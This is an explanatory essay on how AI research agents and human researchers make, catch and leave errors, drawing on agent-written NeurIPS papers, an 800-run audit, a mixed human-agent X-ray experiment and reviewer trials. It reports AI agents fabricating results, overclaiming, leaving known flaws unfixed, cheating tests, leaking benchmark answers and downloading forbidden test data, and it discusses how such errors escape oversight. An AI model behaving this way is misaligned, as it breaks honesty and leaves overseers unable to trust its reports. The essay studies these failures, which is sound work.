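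Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. For each project it had $3,000 in credit for calls to the model, further credit for graphics processors, its own computer and full web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution, helped set the budgets and then reviewed the finished papers as they would conference submissions.

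| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from one bug that the researchers had to fix. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early attempts.

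### What the reviewers objected to

In the TabPFN project, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal signals can't provide a better alarm. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed signals don't show that none will work. He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent tested don't work. The agent's results were therefore probably right, but they didn't support such a broad conclusion.

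The paper also proposed an alarm that doesn't use the model's internals. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Nguyen thought this method was either the same as one published method or part of another.

In the Personas project, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that the agent had chosen its five traits, such as "cheerful" and "formal", without any principle. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. A model that had picked up the vocabulary would score well even if its personality had not changed.

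Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes a publishable result | Both agents relied on artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as important findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of designing a better experiment |
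| Failure to start again | Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards |
| Poor use of resources | Both spent less than half of their credit for model calls, and one declared itself finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool available to it |

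The agents abandoned ideas too early and stayed with a poor one too long. They started with their boldest hypothesis, dropped it after an underpowered test, and moved on to something less ambitious. By the end of the first day they had reached their weakest idea, and they spent the rest of the project refining it. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but neither agent took this as a reason to start again.

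### Claims the agents withdrew

Kirgis and colleagues checked the model calls and all the code, and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. Seven of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting or p-hacking.

The logs also contain several cases in which agents judged their evidence correctly. The Personas agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, found that the result overturned its main claim, and withdrew the claim. In the TabPFN project, repeating the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the negative result, which would have made a more exciting paper. The agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible overall score but commended its honesty and full account of its limitations.

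That candour also made the papers hard to read. Africa found the Personas paper so heavily hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done. The agent's own reviewer complained about a 40-line passage that argued with imaginary reviewers.

### The repeat and its limits

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures. They gave this agent the same amount of time and money. It also ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and honestly reported a negative result. But it found and used a dataset with a real change in it, while the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

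Unlike the other model, which underspent, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money had gone on trying out hypotheses, so little remained for testing the best one at scale or writing the paper. Both models seem to have misjudged how much work their budgets would cover.

The rejections of the two projects are weak evidence of poor work, because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions. Two randomly chosen human submissions would both be rejected about 56% of the time (0.75²). The low scores and the reviewers' specific objections are stronger evidence.

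The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment that he wouldn't have put in a real review. However, other people can check the main objections without sharing his preferences. They can check whether the agent measured a trait by counting words from its training style, and they can see that a few failed signals don't rule out all others.

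The design also put the agents at a disadvantage. They had six days, while the original researchers had spent months. They had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, and this requirement may have pushed them towards a negative result. No human team worked on the questions under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have published both reviews, but outsiders can check the detailed logs and the agent's paper only for the Personas project, because the original TabPFN paper isn't public yet.

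### An audit of 800 research runs

The audit by Fei and colleagues covers far more runs but in much less depth. Eight combinations of agent software and model each attempted 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields, with a four-hour limit per task. The tasks came from published papers, and 70 had no score for the agent to improve.

The researchers labelled the failures in four steps:

1. Experts read complete runs, wrote down every failure they saw, and grouped similar ones until new runs stopped producing new kinds. This gave 45 patterns, such as "overclaiming" and "shallow search".
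2. Three experts labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds, until they mostly agreed.
3. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, examined the files, code and logs of every run and wrote a list of problems, with evidence for each.
4. In a separate step, an AI matched each problem to one of the 45 patterns, or to none.

There were 12,712 hits, or about 16 per run, counting each pattern at most once per run. Fei and colleagues sort the patterns into four groups by cause. Lapses of scientific integrity, such as shortcuts and overclaiming, account for 33.5% of the hits. Claims that the evidence doesn't support account for 31.0%, shallow or inflexible thinking for 27.6%, and engineering faults for only 7.9%.

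The 7.9% engineering share doesn't show that coding mistakes are rare, because some of them are counted in other groups. The engineering group covers problems such as crashes, numerical errors and broken output files. Code that does something different from the described method occurred in 72.1% of runs, but it is in another group. Moving it to engineering would raise that group's share to 12.4%. Data leakage and fitting to the grader are under integrity.

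The most common pattern, in 82.5% of runs, was noticing a serious flaw during self-review and not fixing it. For example, the agent with the broken neural network wrote in its review that the comparison was "uninterpretable", but still opened its abstract with the 22.4% improvement. It could have retrained the network or, with one extra line, compared both models with a forecast that repeats the last value.

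Fei and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that failures are concentrated in self-checking. The four main self-review patterns account for 14.1% of all hits, slightly less than the 15.1% for the four patterns about writing the report. Among individual patterns, unfixed flaws stand out, and they resemble what Kirgis and colleagues saw over six days. They also fit the overly lenient self-checks in *Into the Unknown*, though the agents that left flaws unfixed had noticed them, while an agent that writes a faulty check hasn't noticed the problem.

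### Why the hits are not error rates

The number of hits depends partly on how many problems the judge was required to report. An automatic check normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28 problems, although it accepted fewer for runs with little to examine. After a rejection, the judge had to produce a new analysis with at least five more problems than the last. The judge was told not to pad the list, and some of the problems it reported matched no pattern. Still, a minimum this high increases the number of problems reported, even if the judge invents none.

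A run with one exaggerated sentence gets the same single hit for overclaiming as a run with ten, and a trivial problem counts as much as one that invalidates the study. One mistake can also produce several hits. The broken neural network could count as a weak baseline, as contrary evidence that the agent ignored, and as a flaw that it noticed but didn't fix.

On the 50 runs labelled by experts, 85.4% of the judge's pattern labels matched the experts', and the judge found 80.7% of the patterns the experts had found. This agreement is good, but it may be lower on the other runs because the experts had refined the definitions on these 50. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each pattern, and they consider the labels about shallow thinking less reliable than the rest. Those labels include unfixed flaws, so the 82.5% figure is one of the less certain ones.

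The counts are more useful for comparing agents, because the same judge applied the same rules to all eight. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest hits (1,396) and Qwen3.7-Max the most (1,818). Opus 4.8 made up results during analysis in three of its 100 runs, and Qwen did so in 36. But Opus 4.8 was no better at keeping its conclusions within its evidence. It overclaimed in 86 runs, and Qwen in 80.

Fei and colleagues contrast the agents with a human researcher who checks results and has to fix a broken baseline before publication, but they had no evidence from human projects to support this. The weak baselines in published work on film and product recommendation suggest that human researchers don't always fix them either. Running the same judge on complete records from human projects would show which of the 45 patterns are specific to agents, but few research groups keep such records.

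### How people judge evidence they disagree with

Experiments have found that people are consistently biased in favour of what they already believe. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which study design produced which result. Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, whichever design it used.

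Scientists' prior beliefs also affect how they judge evidence. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested science graduate students and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as higher in quality. The effect was larger for general impressions of quality than for specific points, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

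Some of this may be reasonable. If a careful measurement seems to contradict a well-tested law of physics, the measurement is more likely to be wrong than the law, so it makes sense to trust the study less. Koehler acknowledges this argument, but it works only if good evidence supports the prior belief, and people on opposite sides of a dispute can't both have strong evidence that they are right.

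Reviewers can also be less alert to errors when they prefer a paper's result. For *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented paper. The methods were identical, but one version reported a difference between two treatments and the other reported none. Reviewers recommended publication for 97.3% of the positive versions and 80.0% of the no-difference versions. They caught an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. These reviewers favoured positive results rather than a particular belief, but both preferences can lead reviewers to criticise a claim less.

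None of these experiments involved machine learning, and all of them asked people to judge somebody else's study. Researchers may be more biased about their own work because they have more to lose. But they also know more about its weaknesses and can run another experiment, which the participants couldn't do.

### Defending a claim or adding caveats

In the human experiments, people judged evidence more leniently when they liked the result. The agents in the two NeurIPS projects instead abandoned favorable results and then qualified the rest until they claimed little. A biased person is therefore more likely to publish a positive claim that is wrong, while agents like these are more likely to publish a weak or negative claim that is of little use.

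The contrast doesn't always hold, because agents also defend claims. When Miao and colleagues gave agents a belief about immigration, the agents explained away results that didn't fit it. The findings on Claude Opus 4.8 also seem to conflict. It overclaimed in 86 of 100 runs in the audit but withdrew its strongest claims in the NeurIPS projects.

Differences between the studies could explain this. The agents in the audit had at most four hours and reviewed their own report once at the end, while those in the NeurIPS projects had six days and many rounds of outside criticism. An agent that overclaims may add caveats after enough negative reviews. The audit's label covers exaggerating a finding as well as concealing negative results, so the 86 runs don't show how often Opus 4.8 concealed anything. Nobody has tested these explanations by giving the same agent the same question with and without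 repeated reviews.

A conclusion can overclaim even when it comes with caveats. The TabPFN agent listed its limitations thoroughly but still claimed far too much, because "no internal signal can help" is a sweeping statement even though it is negative. An agent that has learned to distrust impressive positive results may not be as suspicious of negative ones.

In both studies, the agents often identified a problem correctly but didn't fix the experiment. The NeurIPS agents narrowed their claims or added caveats instead, while the agents in the audit often left the conclusion unchanged. People also leave known problems in place, such as when a deadline is close and they list a missing baseline under "limitations". An agent with days of time and most of its budget left has less excuse. Researchers could compare people and agents directly by giving both the same unfinished project, with a broken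 baseline and enough time to repair it, and recording who reran the experiment, narrowed the claim, only added a caveat or left the conclusion unchanged.

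## Which errors get caught, and by whom

A mistake that its author corrects the same afternoon costs a little time. The same mistake in a published paper can mislead everyone who builds on it. For each kind of error, the harm depends on how many are left after the author's own checks and outside review:

surviving errors = errors introduced × share missed

An error that somebody notices but nobody fixes counts as missed here. Such unfixed flaws were the most frequent failure in the audit of 800 research runs described earlier.

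### Making fewer errors but leaving more

In this invented example, the same reviewers check 100 studies from each of two groups. The reviewers are equally good at spotting a given kind of error in either group's work.

| Kind of error (invented figures) | Share missed | Group A makes | Group A leaves | Group B makes | Group B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculated figure | 10% | 60 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
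| Weak baseline | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Number taken from the wrong run | 90% | 10 | 9 | 30 | 27 |
| Total | | 90 | 25 | 60 | 34 |

Group B makes a third fewer errors than group A, but about a third more remain after review because half of group B's errors are of a kind that reviewers rarely notice. If the reviewers get the run logs and miss only 20% of the numbers taken from the wrong run, 18 of group A's errors remain and 13 of group B's. The way people check the work can therefore determine which group's published work is more reliable.

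Some studies record who caught which errors, and others plant errors to measure how many a reviewer misses, but few do both for the same work.

### Three X-ray experiments by a mixed team

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* has the most detailed record of who catches whose errors. In three sessions totalling more than 50 hours, one scientist and a team of agents used an X-ray beam at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map how tiny rod-shaped crystals pack together in a film. The scientist mostly gave instructions to a lead agent, which passed work to four specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the plots. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

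Afterwards, an AI pipeline went through the messages and listed every correction. For each one, it traced who had introduced the error, who first caught it and who reported the fix. These are the totals for the three sessions:

| Introduced by | Errors | Caught by the human | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by a specialist agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
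| Specialist agents | 145 | 26 | 66 | 53 |
| No identified source | 36 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| All | 392 | 57 | 176 | 159 |

The agents caught 19 of the human's 21 errors. The lead agent caught 46% of its own errors, and the specialists caught 27% of theirs, or 39 errors. The table lists 53 for the specialists because it includes 14 errors that one specialist corrected in another's work.

These shares include only errors that somebody noticed, so they aren't detection rates. The human caught 16% of the errors that came from agents, but might have found many of the others if an agent hadn't caught them first. The record also doesn't show how many errors survived, apart from 12 cases in which somebody caught an error that needed a change but no message reports the change.

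Many of the errors were small. In 146 of the 392 corrections, only someone's belief needed fixing, such as a belief about what a setting was. The labels are fairly reliable. A human annotator accepted the pipeline's full account of who did what in 18 of 21 sampled corrections, and two OpenAI models accepted it in 84% and 79% of all 392.

### What the agents noticed and what the human noticed

The human scientist's errors were mostly wrong facts that an agent could look up. The scientist gave the wrong data folder and a position in the scattering pattern that was off by a factor of ten. In the third session, the scientist said the team had collected no data yet, and the lead agent corrected this by pointing to the files on the disk. The scientist also gave the nominal distance between the sample and the detector, and the analysis agent used a calibration measurement to show that it was inaccurate.

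The human scientist tended to notice results that made no physical sense. In one case, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a map drawn by the reporting agent that the points still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing. The setting was correct, but the program wasn't applying it properly, much like the unused gamma setting described earlier.

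In other cases, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards areas with the wrong type of crystal packing, which led the agents to find a bias in how the program chose its next point. The scientist also noticed that the analysis had fitted orientations where the data had no real peak, and spotted an odd value that the lead agent then traced to the use of the wrong image.

The scientist could do this only because one of the agents kept drawing plots. The number of errors the scientist caught also varied between sessions. In the second, the scientist caught four of the lead agent's 73 errors, while the specialists caught 43, many of them false statements about the specialists' own programs. The lead agent had a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can use at once) in that session and had to condense its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other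 sessions. Losing details this way may have caused some of the errors, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Comparing shares of errors with shares of work

The human introduced only 5% of the errors, but also did much less of the work. How much less depends on the measure:

| | Share of errors | Share of messages | Share of text | Errors per 100 messages | Errors per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
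| Human | 5% | 17% | 0.3% | 2.6 | about 120 |
| Lead agent | 48% | 69% | 81% | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Specialist agents | 37% | 14% | 19% | 22 | 12 |

(A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of one. The remaining errors have no identified source.)

The human has the lowest error rate per message and by far the highest per token. Neither measure is satisfactory, because a ten-word instruction can contain two wrong facts while an agent can fill pages with routine details. The rates are also difficult to compare because the human mostly proposed ideas and made decisions, which are hard to label as false, while agents established 97–98% of the findings.

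### 103 teams checking published research

A randomised trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same tasks. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and propose further tests of the paper's conclusion.

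The human-only teams couldn't use AI, and the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, the data or the code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
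| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

A major error is one that could affect the result, such as a wrongly defined variable. The last row covers errors the organisers had identified before the event. It is calculated from the average for all teams (85%) and the adjusted differences between the groups.

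Teams with ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. The difference is statistically significant, but the number found varied widely among the human-only teams. Those using the statistics program Stata found significantly more than any other group, so the size of the gap may depend on a few very successful teams. The trial doesn't show why the assistant didn't help. Some teams may have trusted it too much, but the AI-assisted teams that used it less found fewer errors than those that used it more, though that difference could be due to chance.

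Brodeur and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. The numbers below are adjusted for differences such as team size:

| Type of error | AI-assisted compared with human-only | AI-led compared with human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Running the regression | −0.60 | −0.89 |
| Copying results into the paper | −0.34 | −0.65 |

Only the AI-led teams' shortfalls in the last two rows are clearly larger than chance would explain. Their weakness at finding copying errors is surprising, because finding one only requires comparing the paper with the program's output. However, many AI-led teams never got the program to run, so they had no output to compare. The groups did not clearly differ in how many false errors they reported.

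The trial ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT could run Python, but many of the papers used Stata or R. AI checkers have since improved greatly, as the test on policy evaluation papers showed, so the 37% and the 0.23 are out of date. Nobody has repeated the trial with current agents.

The human-only result doesn't go out of date in the same way. Groups of about three researchers, who had the code, the data and most of a working day, missed nearly four fifths of the known errors in papers from leading journals, errors that the original authors and referees had also missed.

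### Planted errors and peer reviewers

In Litvak's more recent test, AI reviewers read only the paper, and the best system (GPT-5.5) found 71 of the 100 planted errors. Human reviewers in one of the medical trials found an average of 2.6 of nine, or 29%. These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish that AI reviewers are more than twice as good as people.

The models found almost all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he replaced it with a harder one. The 71% therefore partly reflects how hard he made the test, and a different set of errors could have given 50% or 90%.

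The reviewers also had different jobs. A journal reviewer advises an editor on whether to publish, and may stop looking after finding one good reason to reject. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. In general, systems that commented more found more:

| System | Comments | Planted errors found | Errors found per 100 comments |
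|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 512 | 71 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 704 | 66 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 227 | 52 | 23 |
| Reviewer3 | 125 | 30 | 24 |

Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, came last in Litvak's ranking but found the most planted errors per comment. A comment that matches no planted error may still be correct, because the papers already had other faults before Litvak changed them. Still, an editor with time to read ten comments per paper might prefer a different system from the one ranked first.

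Journals also usually assign more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find 64%. In practice they would find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. A proper comparison would give people and AI systems the same papers and the same limit on comments, and have experts judge every comment.

The omissions that every system missed are more informative than the systems' ranking. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (recording the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the deletions. Without those statements, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and kept the best. Post-hoc selection leaves the same kind of gap, since the paper doesn't show what else was tried.

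### Agents that correct themselves and each other

Some evidence about errors that nobody planted comes from an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Maier (2026) summarises the preprint, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People chose the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit the papers. Most of the studies were small machine learning experiments on open language models.

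In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing a result. So agents can withdraw a claim without a human telling them to, but these counts don't give a rate of self-correction, because nobody knows how many wrong claims the same agents left uncorrected.

One laboratory founded a journal in which agents reviewed each other's work. When its referees stopped working because their credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each:

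- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Within two minutes of the editor posting a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

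The journal's ordinary referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts (69%) but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%). The editor could therefore tell almost nothing from an objection about whether the flaw was still there. The corrected drafts disclosed the limitation, but the referees apparently couldn't distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

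Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. But Maier's summary attributes the agents' overall advantage entirely to the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Two Gemini models scored the papers from their text alone, and the same study found text-only judges unreliable. All 21 configurations it tested failed a basic check with scrambled text.

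### The argument that agents' errors are harder to spot

Some researchers expect agents' errors to become harder to catch, even if the agents have no intention of deceiving anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this case about alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Their main argument would apply to any research that people judge by reading it:

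1. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of.
2. On some tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so approval doesn't mean that the work is correct.
3. Training therefore removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the ones they don't.
4. Later reviewers have the same weaknesses as the judges, so they miss the remaining errors too.

The first step is only partly true of machine learning experiments. Developers also train agents on tasks with automatic checks, such as code that has to pass tests, and a persuasive report doesn't make a failing test pass. But agents can exploit those checks too. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases when a coding task was impossible. Human researchers also learn to satisfy referees, who decide what gets published. The argument holds only if this pressure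 is stronger on agents than on humans, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

Good evidence supports the second step. Medical reviewers missed most of the errors deliberately inserted into papers, especially when a paper had a positive result. Most of the immigration analyses by AI agents that had been given a belief in advance also passed statistical review.

The third step is harder to assess. In another invented example, an agent makes 100 errors before training, of which judges would notice 70 and miss 30. Training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, which leaves 7 + 30 = 37. Judges would now miss 81% of the errors, up from 30%, so the typical error is much harder to spot. But they would still miss only 30 errors, so the agent's work after review is no worse than before.

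Agents would leave more surviving errors only if training created new hidden errors as well as removing visible ones. This could happen if an agent learned that a convincing wrong answer is rewarded more than honestly admitting failure, which is also a suggested explanation for fabricated results. None of the studies covered here compares an agent's hidden errors before and after such training.

Whether people catch what agents hide today also seems to depend on where they look. The physics curves that an agent drew from fixed formulas could fool a reviewer who sees only the figures, but not one who reads the scripts. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as tasks get harder to verify.

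They give several other reasons why errors might survive. One is that agents make different mistakes from people, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In the 936-study experiment, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. But an unfamiliar mistake can still be easy to see. The scientist at the X-ray beam had probably never met that fault in the program before, but could see that the points were in the wrong places.

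Volume is another reason errors get missed, and the evidence for it is stronger. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress in several fields of theory and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two of them could review, and they estimate that a full review would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest. If reviewers have ten times as many papers and the same number of hours, they can spend only a tenth as long on each, and they will miss a larger share of the errors even if the agents make no more errors per paper than before.

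### Reading the logs

The fourth step depends on reviewers seeing the same material as the judges. A reviewer who has the run logs can use them to find errors even in a convincing paper, as the claim-to-evidence checker did with many of the misattributed numbers.

To measure how much their research agent's records help an auditor, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by the agent, changed 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with the report alone. The lower score means that the auditor missed most of the altered claims; flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

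Auditors did worse on the records of two other research agents, even when the logs were complete and contained the evidence. One altered report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another file that held the true figure. Another altered report omitted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the omission. Queen and colleagues designed the system that performed best, so an independent test would be useful.

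Human reviewers benefited too. In the trial described earlier, the four who had an audit agent and the full records found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each in an hour, while the other four found one in total. The groups were tiny, and 19 of the first group's 33 findings matched no inserted error. Those 19 could be genuine problems or false alarms.

The audit agent also caught an error that nobody had planted. Queen and colleagues' research agent had downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark, against its instructions. The audit agent traced the leak to a particular round of the project. The researchers restored the state saved before that round, blocked the download and reran the rest. Human projects often can't be corrected so precisely, because few people save every intermediate state.

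### Running the code again

Rerunning an analysis can settle some disagreements that reviewers can't settle by reading. In the 936-study experiment, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. According to Maier, the main conclusion no longer held for 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). Before the reruns, an editor would have had no good way to tell which of the major criticisms mattered, and the minor ones changed the conclusion too often to be ignored.

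Agents make reruns easier by getting someone else's code to run, but the computing can still be expensive. Although most of the experiments in this study used models with at most 14 billion parameters, fully rerunning an ICML 2026 oral paper would typically have cost thousands of dollars.

A rerun also repeats any flaw in the design, such as a test that could never have answered the question. Interpretation was the agents' weakest point in the 936 studies. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that there was no effect. A rerun could reproduce every number in those abstracts without exposing this mistake.

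### Asking a different model

Reviewers from another model family should help if they have different weaknesses. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, but combining models from different companies raised the total from 71 to 91, and adding the two commercial tools brought it to 93.

Even so, the systems' misses overlapped. If all the errors had been equally hard and the eleven systems had missed them independently, any given error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping them all. Seven of the 100 did. A reviewer therefore can't multiply the miss rates together and assume that almost nothing gets through. The result doesn't measure how similar the models are, because some of the systems were versions of the same model and some errors were clearly harder than others.

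Combining reviewers also means more comments to check. The eleven systems made 3,641 in total, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates and an unknown number of false alarms. A tired reader may dismiss a comment that identifies a real error.

The comparison of methods in the immigration study suggests that a person may add more variety than another model does. The scientist in the X-ray experiments caught faults that agents had overlooked, including one in a setting that the lead agent had already confirmed. All the agents on that team came from one company, so the experiments can't show whether another company's model would have caught the same faults.

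More reviewers of any kind are unlikely to catch omissions as long as they all read the same paper. A log of every run would let them see what the authors left out.
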